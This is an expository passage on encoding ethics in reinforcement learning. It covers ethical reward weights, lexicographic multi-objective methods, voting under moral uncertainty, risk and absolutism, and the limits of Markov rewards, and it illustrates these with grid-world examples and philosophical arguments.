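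A larger weight helps. At a weight of 20, the ethical policy has a total of 5.39 and the norm-abiding one 3.83, so an agent would have to fall 29% short of the best total before it settled for the norm-abiding policy. Occasional breaches could still go unnoticed in the average. A designer who knew how far a learner could fall short could choose a weight that left every unethical deterministic policy further behind than that, but designers who train neural networks seldom have such a bound. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also caution that an excessive weight can make agents disregard their individual objective and harm their learning. A designer who uses a neural network therefore can't rely on the theorem alone and has to test what the trained agent does.

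### A weight fits one environment

The number 7.1 is correct only for the game it came from. Suppose someone doubles all the individual rewards, so that the goal is worth 40 and each tick of delay costs 2, but keeps the weight at 7.1. The totals become:

- unethical: 9.34 − 3.55 = 5.79
- norm-abiding: 2.86 + 0.85 = 3.71
- ethical: 1.18 + 1.70 = 2.88

The unethical policy is now the best, although the norms, the map and the ethical reward are unchanged. The weight would have to exceed 14 for the ethical policy to be the best again. A weight of 7.1 is so close to the original minimum that a 1.5% rise in the individual rewards would be enough for the norm-abiding policy to overtake the ethical one.

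The required weight also depends on the map. If the bin were one tick further away, the ethical agent would put the rubbish in it on the sixth tick and arrive on the seventh. By the same reasoning that gave 7, the weight would have to exceed 17.

The computer scientist Peter Vamplew and colleagues criticised weighted sums on similar grounds in 2018. According to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, Vamplew's group objected that the relative scale of the individual rewards strongly influences what the agent learns. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues respond by calculating the weight for each environment instead of guessing it. In the 2023 paper they prove that, under the assumptions of their method, multiplying the ethical rewards by any positive number doesn't change the ethical behaviour that the process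 makes optimal, because the process adjusts the weight to compensate. This protection depends on recalculating the weight after every change, so a designer who reuses an old weight in a new environment doesn't have it.

### Several agents: the ethical gathering game

The 2023 paper extends the method to several agents that learn at the same time. This is harder because the best policy for one agent can depend on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for a weight that makes ethical conduct dominant, meaning that it is best for each agent whatever the others do. Each agent can then learn it without having to predict the others.

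They prove that a large enough weight exists if every agent has a policy that is best for the ethical objective whatever the others do, and also best for its individual objective among ethical policies. To calculate the weight, they assume that an agent needs the most encouragement to behave ethically when everyone else already does. They have in mind situations where a few agents can do all that ethics requires, as when one passer-by is enough to save a drowning child.

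Their test is a version of the gathering game, in which two agents collect apples on a four-by-three grid. Three of the cells grow apples. On each tick, an empty apple cell has a 5% chance of growing a new apple if no agent is standing on it. Each agent needs ten apples to survive, but one agent is more efficient and gets the apple whenever both step onto the same cell. The researchers added a donation box, where either agent can leave or take apples.

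An agent's individual reward is −1 for every tick it has fewer than ten apples, +1 for each apple it gathers and −1 for each apple it gives away. The moral value is beneficence, or acting for the good of others. The ethical reward is −1 for trying to take from the box when the agent already has enough apples, and +0.7 for donating when it has more than enough and the box isn't full. Such a donation changes the agent's immediate reward by $0.7w_e - 1$, which is positive only if the ethical weight $w_e$ is above about 1.43.

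To find the weight, the researchers treat the game as a separate problem for each agent. They first compute each agent's best ethical policy. They then hold one agent to its ethical policy and use the single-agent algorithm to calculate the weight the other needs. When the box has room for five apples, the less efficient agent needs a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one needs 1.6. Both agents get the larger weight because the researchers consider it unfair to reward one more than the other for the same good deed.

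They trained the agents with independent Q-learning for 60,000 episodes in each environment, then ran 50 simulations of 400 ticks. The table gives the average number of apples at the end. The Gini ratio measures inequality between the two agents, from 0 if they have the same number of apples to 1 if one has them all.

| Environment | Ethical weight | Less efficient agent | Efficient agent | In the box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
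|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | none | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box holds 1 apple | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box holds 5 apples | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box holds 15 apples | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

Without the ethical reward, neither agent donated, and the less efficient agent starved in 60% of the simulations. With the reward, the efficient agent first secured its own ten apples and then donated its surplus, which the less efficient agent took until it had enough. It also donated once it had a surplus. The number of apples in the game barely changed, so the agents survived by sharing rather than by gathering more.

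When the researchers changed only the size of the box, the weight went from 2.2 to 2.6 to 1.9. Because it rose and then fell, a designer could not have guessed the third weight from the first two.

Agents receive the ethical reward for donating whenever the box has room, whether or not anyone needs the apple, so they kept filling the box after both were safe. With the largest box, nearly fifteen apples lay unused at the end, and the two agents together had 27 apples, compared with 43 with the smallest box. Both agents survived in either case.

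The experiment supports the theory but isn't a strict test of it. The researchers recorded only whether an agent had no apples, too few, exactly enough or a surplus, which kept the number of states at 18,432 instead of more than 5 million. An agent with nine apples and an agent with two are in the same state, although only the first is one apple away from having enough. What happens next no longer depends on the recorded state alone, so the usual proof that Q-learning finds an optimal policy doesn't directly apply.

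To compute the weight, the designer must already work out how each agent should behave. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify training the agents anyway on the grounds that the designer may not control their learning algorithms. They also tried agents that rank the two objectives themselves and receive no combined reward. When these agents ranked the ethical objective first, both survived, though the efficient one had about five fewer apples than under the combined reward. When they ranked the individual objective first, only the efficient agent survived. A combined reward gives even an agent that only maximises its reward a reason to donate.

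### Does a weight put a price on wrongdoing?

A finite weight makes breaking a norm equivalent to losing some amount of individual reward. At a weight of 7.1, hitting the other agent reduces the combined reward by 7.1. An agent one step from its goal loses 7 by arriving a tick later, because it gets −1 and then 14 instead of 20 at once. Under the combined reward, hitting the other agent is therefore about as bad as arriving one tick late.

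Weighting ethics in a sum looks like imposing a fine rather than a prohibition, because any breach is worthwhile if the reward for it is large enough. Raising the weight only raises the reward required. By contrast, someone who refuses to steal usually isn't refusing because the goods are worth too little. The sum also assumes that moral and personal goods share a scale, so that some amount of punctuality is worth exactly as much as not injuring a person. If ethics and self-interest are what philosophers call incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them, then no weight correctly expresses how they compare.

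A defender of the method can reply that the weight was not meant to express this. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define the ethical-optimal policy without a weight, as the fully ethical policy that does best on the task. This definition already ranks ethics first. The weight only gets an ordinary learning algorithm to follow that ranking, and its exact size has no moral meaning. If it were an estimate of how bad it is to hurt someone, multiplying it by a thousand should make a difference, but in the civility game, weights of 7.1, 71 and 7,100 all make the same policy optimal.

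The reply succeeds as long as the agent stays in the environment for which the designer calculated the weight and learns an optimal policy there. Under those conditions, no available gain outweighs a breach, so the agent behaves as if it had a strict ranking. If either condition fails, a large enough gain may outweigh a breach. Doubling the individual rewards made hitting the other agent the more rewarding choice, which could not have happened under a strict ranking. Choosing the smallest sufficient weight makes such a failure more likely, because it leaves almost no margin for change.

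The reply also covers only how ethics is weighed against the task. Within the ethical reward, praise for good deeds can still offset the penalty for a breach wherever the assumption behind the soundness theorem fails. A larger ethical weight doesn't prevent this, because it multiplies the penalty and the praise equally.

### Moral theories without a common unit

The problem of scale also arises within ethics, when a designer is unsure which moral theory is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider an agent that divides its confidence between several theories. Each theory $i$ has its own reward function $W_i$ and a credence $C_i$, which is the probability that the theory is correct. The obvious approach is to weight each theory's reward by its credence and add them up:

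$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i\,W_i(s,a,s')$$

Weighting each theory's scores by its credence and adding them up works if all the theories use the same unit. But a utilitarian theory might measure well-being, while a duty-based theory might count broken rules, and nobody knows how many units of one equal a unit of the other. Suppose theory A has credence 0.6 and scores two actions at 10 and 0, while theory B has credence 0.4 and scores them at 0 and 1,000. The weighted sum is 6 for the first action and 400 for the second. Theory B decides the outcome although the designer thinks it less likely to be true, possibly only because its scores are in smaller units.

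Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not the scale of its rewards, a principle they call proportional say. One way to apply it is Nash voting. Each theory gets the same budget for an episode and spends it on votes for or against the available actions. The system multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, and the agent takes the action with the largest total. Training adjusts how each theory spends its budget so that the agent's actions score better under that theory.

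This encourages tactical voting. A theory that only slightly prefers one action may put all its votes on it, so a compromise that suits every theory fairly well but that no theory ranks first cannot win. A theory with little at stake in an episode also has no reason to save its votes, so it has as much influence as a theory with a lot at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman also found it hard to get the voting to stabilise.

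Their alternative, variance voting, calculates the votes directly from each theory's expected returns. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the return that theory $i$ expects from action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu_i(s)$ its average over all the actions there. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ measures how widely the theory's returns spread around this average, across the states that the agent encounters. Its square root, $\sigma_i$, sets the scale of the theory's vote:

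$$v_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

The agent multiplies each vote by the theory's credence, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. In the example, theory A's scores become votes of 1 and −1, and theory B's become −1 and 1. The first action now wins by 0.2 to −0.2, in line with the credences. Multiplying all of theory B's scores by a thousand would increase their spread by the same factor, so the votes would stay the same. In practice, a tiny constant added to the variance prevents division by zero.

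No voting method avoids every problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting system without randomness can't satisfy two reasonable conditions at once unless a single voter decides everything. The first is that the system never chooses an option if there is another that every voter prefers. The second is that adding an option never makes a previously rejected one win. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but don't prove, that Nash voting violates the first condition.

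If a designer treated the individual reward as one more theory, variance voting would also remove the effect of doubling the individual rewards in the civility game. But self-interest would then have a share of the vote, and it would win whenever enough individual reward was at stake. Proportional say settles how to compare rewards without a common unit, but it doesn't put ethics first, because it is meant for moral theories that each have some claim to be right.

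## Ranking ethics strictly above self-interest

A strict ranking puts ethics first without needing a common unit. The agent compares its options on the ethical reward alone, and uses the individual reward only to choose between options that tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries work the same way: the second letter of a word matters only between words that share the first. For the returns $V_e$ and $V_0$, with ethics ranked first:

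$$(V_e, V_0) \succ (V_e', V_0') \iff V_e > V_e' \ \text{ or } \ \left(V_e = V_e' \text{ and } V_0 > V_0'\right)$$

In the civility game, the policy that uses the bin has the highest ethical return, so it ranks first. Doubling the individual rewards, which changed the result under the weighted sum, does not change this ranking.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues made the general case for such methods in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018). They argued that ethical, legal and safety frameworks all require weighing several factors that may conflict, and that maximising a single expected total is poorly suited to this. They proposed keeping the utilities in a vector and choosing actions by a non-linear rule rather than a weighted sum. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) takes up the claim in a review of the field's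 ethical side, and suggests that each reward in the vector could represent a virtue.

### How an agent learns a ranking

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition for any number of ranked rewards. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on reward $i$. Start with the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies and narrow it down one reward at a time:

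$$\Pi_i = \left\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} \;:\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i \right\}$$

If every $\epsilon_i$ is zero, only policies that are exactly the best on reward 1 are compared on reward 2, and so on. A positive $\epsilon_i$ adds slack, so policies slightly below the best also remain.

Their learning method extends Q-learning. The agent keeps one table of estimated returns for each reward. To choose an action, it starts with the ethical table and discards every action whose estimated return is more than a small tolerance $\tau$ below the best. It then does the same with the next table, using only the actions that are left. As in ordinary Q-learning, it sometimes tries a random action instead.

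The update rule changes in one place:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left(R_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $s'$ is the next state, and $\Delta_i(s')$ contains only the actions that remain after the comparison on all higher-ranked rewards. Without this restriction, the values in the individual table would include future gains that the agent could collect only by breaking a norm.

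The agent needs a tolerance because learned estimates almost never tie exactly. If two harmless actions have ethical estimates of 0.2401 and 0.2399, an agent with no tolerance always takes the first, and the individual reward never affects the choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the tolerance is smaller than any real difference between two actions. They admit that the smallest such difference is usually not known in advance.

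The proven guarantee is weaker for a larger tolerance. In the long run, the agent's loss on the top reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, because it may give up $\tau$ at every step and the discounted losses add up. With a tolerance of $\tau = 0.01$ and the civility game's discount factor of $\gamma = 0.7$, the loss is at most about 0.03. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can reach 1, a whole breach. As with ethical embedding, the guarantee doesn't cover the training period.

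A second version of the method, suited to neural networks, improves the policy directly using a weighted sum of the objectives. To maintain the ranking, the algorithm raises the weight on the ethical objective when ethical performance drops below the level already reached, and lowers it again when performance recovers.

### Thresholds and the Bellman equation

A designer can specify how much ethical return is enough instead of demanding the most possible. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a ranking in which every objective except the last has a threshold $t_i$. The agent compares $\min(V_i, t_i)$ instead of $V_i$, so all returns above the threshold count as equal. Unlike slack, a threshold is absolute. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" sets a threshold, while "at most 20% slower than the fastest route" sets a slack.

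Setting a threshold takes more prior knowledge than using a strict ranking. If the threshold is higher than the environment allows, no policy can reach it. If it is too low, the agent stops prioritizing ethics when it could still do better. Skalse and colleagues list as an advantage of their method that the designer doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is attainable.

Thresholds also undermine Q-learning, which relies on the Bellman equation. The equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This assumes that the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal from the point where it starts. Tercan and Prabhu state that the equation does not hold for thresholded rankings.

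A small example shows why. A courier on a bicycle goes down two streets in turn, and on each it can ride on the pavement, which costs 1 in ethical reward. Doing so saves more time on the first street than on the second. The designer tolerates one such breach per trip, so the threshold is −1. (There is no discounting.)

| Street where the courier uses the pavement | Ethical return | Individual return |
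|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 5 |
| First only | −1 | 10 |
| Both | −2 | 15 |

The best plan is to use the pavement on the first street only, but a Q-learner works backwards from the end. On the second street alone, using the pavement incurs a penalty of 1, which is within the threshold, and gains 5, so the agent learns to use it. Its estimates for the first street then include that later penalty, and using the pavement there too would bring the total to −2, which is beyond the threshold. The agent therefore stays on the road on the first street and earns 5 instead of 10.

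An earlier breach uses up the allowance, but the state doesn't record it. A strict ranking avoids this problem because past rewards add the same amount to every remaining option, so their order doesn't change.

Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew's group with finding the first known failure of this kind, in which the learner ignored rewards it had already received. They add that existing methods can produce an agent that never reaches its goal in a common class of problems, where reaching the goal is the main objective and the lesser ones concern the route. They propose adjusting the whole policy instead of relying on step-by-step values, looking for changes that improve the most important unmet objective without making higher-ranked ones worse. In their experiments, this worked on the cases where thresholded Q-learning had failed, but they claim only that it could potentially solve the general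 problem.

### Why a finite weight can reproduce a strict ranking

Skalse and colleagues write that there is generally no straightforward way to encode a strict ranking in a single reward. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* that, for any finite environment, some set of positive weights can encode one. The two claims concern different sets of options.

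The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function can assign a single number to every pair of real numbers in a way that matches their lexicographic order. Suppose such a function $u$ existed. For any ethical return $x$, the pair $(x,1)$ ranks above $(x,0)$, so $u(x,1)$ is larger than $u(x,0)$, and there is a fraction between them. For a higher ethical return, both values of $u$ must be higher still, so the intervals never overlap and each contains a different fraction. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers, but Georg Cantor had proved that there are fewer.

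The argument needs ethical returns that lie arbitrarily close together. The finitely many deterministic policies of a finite environment leave a smallest gap between them, so a large enough weight exists, as in the completeness theorem for a single value. An example from the 2023 paper has four actions and three ranked values:

| Rewards, most important value first | Total with weights 100, 10, 1 | Total with weights 4, 3, 1 |
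|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 3 | 843 | 47 |
| 8, 1, −2 | 808 | 33 |
| 2, 5, 3 | 253 | 26 |
| −1, 5, 4 | −46 | 15 |

Both sets of weights order the actions lexicographically. The proof for any number of values is by induction. It combines all the lower values into one reward with suitable weights, then gives the top value a weight large enough to rank it above that combination.

The weights only have to put the right policies at the top of the ranking. An agent that may randomise has infinitely many policies, and their ethical returns can be arbitrarily close, so a finite weight will generally misorder some of them. This doesn't affect an agent that finds the optimal policy, but it matters if the agent has to settle for a worse one or if someone adds an option that is only very slightly less ethical than the best.

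A strict ranking departs from ordinary decision theory in such close calls. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility maximisation from a few axioms. One of them, continuity, requires that if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to them as Y. Let X be earning 100 without a breach, Y earning nothing without a breach, and Z a breach. A strict ranking violates continuity because it makes every gamble with any chance of Z worse than Y. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives lexicographic objectives from axioms and states the strong assumption behind them, that the agent prefers an infinitesimal gain on the first objective to a large gain on the second.

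### When every option carries some risk

Suppose policy A breaches a norm with probability 0.001 and earns 100, while policy B breaches it with probability 0.0009 and earns nothing. If a breach has an ethical reward of −1, the ethical returns are −0.001 for A and −0.0009 for B.

| Rule | Policy the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Strict ranking | B |
| Ranking with a slack of 0.001 | A |
| Weighted sum, ethical weight 1,000 | A |
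| Weighted sum, ethical weight above 1,000,000 | B |

Under the strict ranking, the agent gives up 100 in individual reward on every run to prevent one breach in 10,000 runs, which is a million for each breach it avoids. It would give up the same amount even if the chance of a breach differed only in the tenth decimal place. The problem doesn't arise in the grid games because a policy can avoid every breach with certainty, and often several do. On a real road, almost any choice slightly changes the chance of hurting someone, so policies would rarely tie on ethics and the individual reward would rarely affect the choice between them. A delivery robot would stay in its depot if that were the safest option.

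The agent would also need a great deal of experience to apply the ranking correctly. To detect a difference between 0.001 and 0.0009 by trial, it would have to run each policy about 760,000 times for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. Some slack is reasonable simply because the agent can't tell such close options apart.

But slack causes new problems. A slack of 0.001 is larger than B's entire risk, and it is fixed regardless of how much the agent gains. If we add a policy C that breaches with probability 0.0018 and earns 101, C is within 0.001 of B, so the agent switches from A to C and nearly doubles its risk for one extra unit of reward. If we then add a policy D that never breaches and earns nothing, C is too far from the best ethical return, so the agent goes back to A. Adding D has changed the agent's choice between A and C, even though the agent doesn't choose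 D.

In a paper on autonomous driving, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) compare whole distributions of returns instead of averages. The paper, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, shares only its main title with the axiomatic one. For each ranked objective, the agent keeps the actions that no other action dominates. This comparison can distinguish a certain small harm from a rare disaster with the same average. It doesn't settle the choice between A and B, since B's distribution is at least as good as A's at every point and better at some.

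Moral philosophers have debated the same problem for duties that are supposed to be absolute. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be innocent. If any chance of his innocence rules out shooting, an absolute duty not to kill the innocent forbids nearly all defence of others. The absolutist therefore needs a limit, such as a 5% chance of innocence, below which shooting is permitted.

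Suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The theory permits shooting either one, since 4% is within the limit. But it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is $1 - 0.96^2$, or 7.8%, which is over the limit. Michael Huemer, in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), raises the problem of risk as an objection to theories that give one kind of consideration strict priority over another.

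An artificial agent with slack faces a version of this problem. If it accepts a 0.001 risk of a breach at each of 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one breach is about 63%. Skalse and colleagues' definition removes the contradiction by judging whole policies, so each run is judged only once. But the designer still decides how long a run is, and a slack of 0.001 per day permits far more risk than 0.001 per year.

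Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that duties of this kind protect individuals, so the risk to one skier should not be added to the risk to the other. If each shooting is permissible on its own, shooting both skiers is permissible too. A designer could imitate this by using a separate ethical reward and slack for each person. The reply removes the inconsistency, but an agent facing a thousand such skiers would be allowed to shoot them all, including about forty innocent people. Repeated small risks to the same person would also still add up.

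Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach gave a different answer in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), using ordinary expected utility theory. If the value of a lesser good has an upper limit, an absolutist can hold that no amount of it outweighs a life. Such an absolutist would never accept a certain death in exchange for the lesser good, but might accept a small enough chance of one.

A finite ethical weight has much the same effect. If the agent can never earn more than 100 on its task, a weight of 1,000 means that a guaranteed breach is never worth the gain, but the agent still chooses A over B. A weighted sum allows sensible decisions about small risks because it trades off wrongdoing against task reward, though this looked like a defect when the choice was between certain outcomes. The Barcelona method would not compute a weight of 1,000, however. Under the 2022 definition, neither A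 nor B is ethical, because both have some chance of a breach. Under the 2023 paper's lexicographic definition, B is the ethical policy, and the required weight is over a million.

### A car with three ranked values

That 2023 paper is an early workshop version of Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues' *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), which extends ethical embedding from one moral value to several. They define a value system as a set of values with a complete ranking. They treat the agent's individual objective as a further value, called achievement, and the earlier version requires at least one other value to rank above it. The ethical policy is the lexicographically best one under the ranking.

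As described in 2023, the algorithm has three steps. It computes the convex hull, which the proof above guarantees will include the ethical policy. It sorts the policies on the hull by the ranking and takes the first, $\pi^*$. Finally, it looks for weights $w$ that make $\pi^*$ optimal, using linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints:

$$\min_w \; w \cdot V^{\pi^*} \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot V^{\pi^*} \ge w \cdot V^{\pi} + \epsilon \ \text{ for every other } \pi, \qquad w_i > 0, \qquad w_{\text{achievement}} = 1$$

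The small positive number $\epsilon$ ensures that $\pi^*$ scores strictly higher than the alternatives. The researchers include the minimisation because they assume that ethical rewards cost the designer something.

In the experiment, a car drives across a grid towards its destination, with safety ranked above comfort and comfort above achievement. It can move up, left or right at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per tick. Two pedestrians choose at random which crossing to use and sometimes stop. The car gets 14 for arriving and −1 for each tick before that. It loses 10 in safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 in comfort for driving over a bump.

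Of the 14 policies to sort, the ethical one avoids every pedestrian and every bump and has an individual return of 6. A policy that considers only achievement has an individual return of 10 but loses 27.5 in safety and comfort combined. The linear program produced weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a Q-learning agent trained on the combined reward learned the ethical policy. The group reports in the 2026 abstract that the agent's learned behaviour depends on the ranking.

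Comfort has a larger weight than safety, although safety ranks higher. This may be a mistake, since the 2023 text sometimes swaps the two. With these weights, the penalty is 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for driving over a bump. If the car had to do one or the other, the combined reward would be higher for hitting the pedestrian. Even if the two weights were swapped, the penalty for hitting someone would be no larger than the penalty for 7.5 ticks of delay. The weights are correct for the map in the experiment because one policy there is best on both safety and comfort, so their order makes no difference.

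The designer could have avoided this without increasing the quantity that the paper's program minimises. The ethical policy has returns of 6, 0 and 0, so that quantity is 6 whatever the weights for safety and comfort are. Weights of 1,000 for safety and 30 for comfort would have satisfied the program equally well and preserved the ranking in many more situations.

To measure computing costs, the researchers used WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension for each value. With seven cells per dimension, the average times were:

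| Values | States | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 696 |
| 7 | 823,543 | 17,272 |

The last figure is almost five hours. Part of the increase comes from the number of states, which grows sevenfold with each added value, but the time rises faster than that. Of the 64 combinations of size and number of values, 13 took more than ten hours. Nearly all the time goes into computing the hull. With seven values, sorting its policies and finding the weights took about a hundredth of a second. The hull includes the best policy for every possible ranking, so a designer who changes the ranking only has to repeat these two steps.

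### Does one ranking suit every context?

Knoks and Slavkovik find this approach more promising than the single-reward systems they examine, because several rewards leave room for different kinds of moral reasons. But they object that a fixed ranking gives moral considerations the same relative importance in every situation. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner should break the promise to save a drowning child. If the child only wants company and the friend is waiting for medicine, however, the promise matters more, so a child's welfare doesn't always outrank a promise.

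Knoks and Slavkovik also object to how the value system ranks achievement. At least one value must rank above achievement, but others may rank below it. When some do, the agent sometimes sacrifices a moral value for its own task, which they describe as training it to behave immorally. They regard achievement as self-interest that doesn't belong among moral values. If achievement always ranked last, the agent would pick the policy that is best for its task from among the morally best ones.

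The car in the 2023 experiment ranks achievement last. The drawback of this solution is that the car will take any detour, however long, to spare its passenger one bump. Ranking achievement above comfort would be more sensible. Whether it would also be immoral depends on whether comfort is a moral value at all, given that the passenger presumably wants to arrive too. The objection has more force for values such as honesty, which an agent shouldn't set aside to finish its task sooner.

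Letting the ranking vary could answer the first objection, but the dinner example needs it to change from one situation to the next. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues come close to suggesting a variable ranking when they note that ethicists regard the main principles of bioethics as equally important at first sight, and commonly prioritise some over others depending on the application. Recomputing the weights for a new ranking takes little computation. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) proposes adjusting the preferences between objectives dynamically, so that one system can serve people with different needs. In both cases, the ranking changes between applications or users, not between situations.

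If the designer writes a rule that assigns a ranking to each situation, much of the moral judgement moves into that rule, which has to distinguish the situations where a life is at stake. The rule can also create an incentive to change the situation. For example, a car might normally rank comfort above achievement but reverse the two when its passenger is late. If a bumpy shortcut saves five ticks, the car could gain by wasting two ticks at the start so that the passenger becomes late. Whether it does so depends on whether the bumps are evaluated under the ranking in force at the start or the later one, which a rule that only assigns a ranking to each situation doesn't specify.

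A designer could instead keep a single ranking and divide the values more finely, with saving lives first, then keeping promises, then minor kindnesses. This gives the right answer in both versions of the dinner example. But harms and promises come in degrees, and each division creates a new strict priority. If serious injuries ranked above minor ones, preventing one injury just over the line would take precedence over preventing any number of injuries just under it. Avoiding that requires trade-offs between neighbouring levels, which a strict ranking does not allow.

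In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir compute every Pareto-optimal protocol and let the user choose, so no ranking of values is needed in advance. A protocol is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does better on one value without doing worse on another. Their example is a fire department with several values that may conflict. Each protocol sets how strongly to recommend each action in each state, so it can favour teamwork in one situation and speed in another. The method assumes only that people prefer more of any value when nothing else gets worse. It therefore doesn't guarantee which value takes priority. In the civility game, all three policies are Pareto-optimal, including the one that throws rubbish at people.

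## What a sum of step-by-step rewards cannot express

Weights and strict rankings determine how an ethical reward compares with the individual one. Both require the designer to turn the norm into a number for each action in each state, and the agent to add up these numbers over a run. Researchers call such a reward Markov because it depends only on the current step, not on what happened before. Some norms don't fit this form, whatever numbers the designer chooses.

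### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. If this reward hypothesis is true, a designer can in principle write any moral aim as a reward. *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, argues that all the abilities that make up intelligence can arise from maximising a reward, and that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

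In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that agents can learn by maximising rewards but object to using only one. Silver's group had suggested that a kitchen robot might maximise its user's healthy eating, positive feedback or endorphin levels. With a single reward, the robot must pursue one of these or a fixed mixture. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted mixture misses compromises inside the convex hull and can't represent a lexicographic order. An agent that learns about each reward separately can also adapt quickly when its priorities change. They add that building a generally intelligent machine around a single reward would create unacceptable risks of unethical behaviour.

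An agent might become intelligent by maximising a single number even if no single number expressed what people want from it. Machine ethics therefore depends more on Sutton's hypothesis about goals than on the later hypothesis about intelligence.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what Sutton's hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and temporal γ-indifference is new. Some ordinary moral views conflict with each of them:

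| Axiom | Requirement | A moral view that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy are sometimes impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go round in a circle | A gain can justify a slightly higher risk of harm, but not a much higher one, even if many small increases lead there |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | Tossing a coin between two people with equal claims is better than simply picking one |
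| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | No gain justifies any chance of a breach |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures can weaken a preference between them, but not reverse it | Walking on is normally fine, but not after hitting someone |

The example of justice and mercy comes from Bowling and colleagues, who cite the philosopher Ruth Chang. The last axiom matters most for norms that depend on the past. Let $u$ be the utility of a history, $t$ a step, and $A$ and $B$ two ways in which things might continue. The axiom then amounts to:

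$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

Let $t \cdot A$ mean that step $t$ happens first and $A$ follows, and let $\gamma(t)$ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may differ between steps. Putting $t$ before both $A$ and $B$ multiplies the difference between their values by $\gamma(t)$, which can't change its sign. Suppose $A$ is helping someone and $B$ is walking on. A contrary-to-duty obligation to help after hitting them would require the sign to change when $t$ is the hit, so a sum of step-by-step rewards can't express it.

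*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from these axioms that a reward can encode only goals whose parts are comparable and share a common measure. It recommends staying open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

### Tasks without a Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, using only a reward. Alice can specify the task in three ways:

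- as a set of acceptable policies, which must all do better than every other policy
- as an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
- as an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, again possibly with gaps

Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of these, no Markov reward can express some tasks in some environments. Their smallest counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state.

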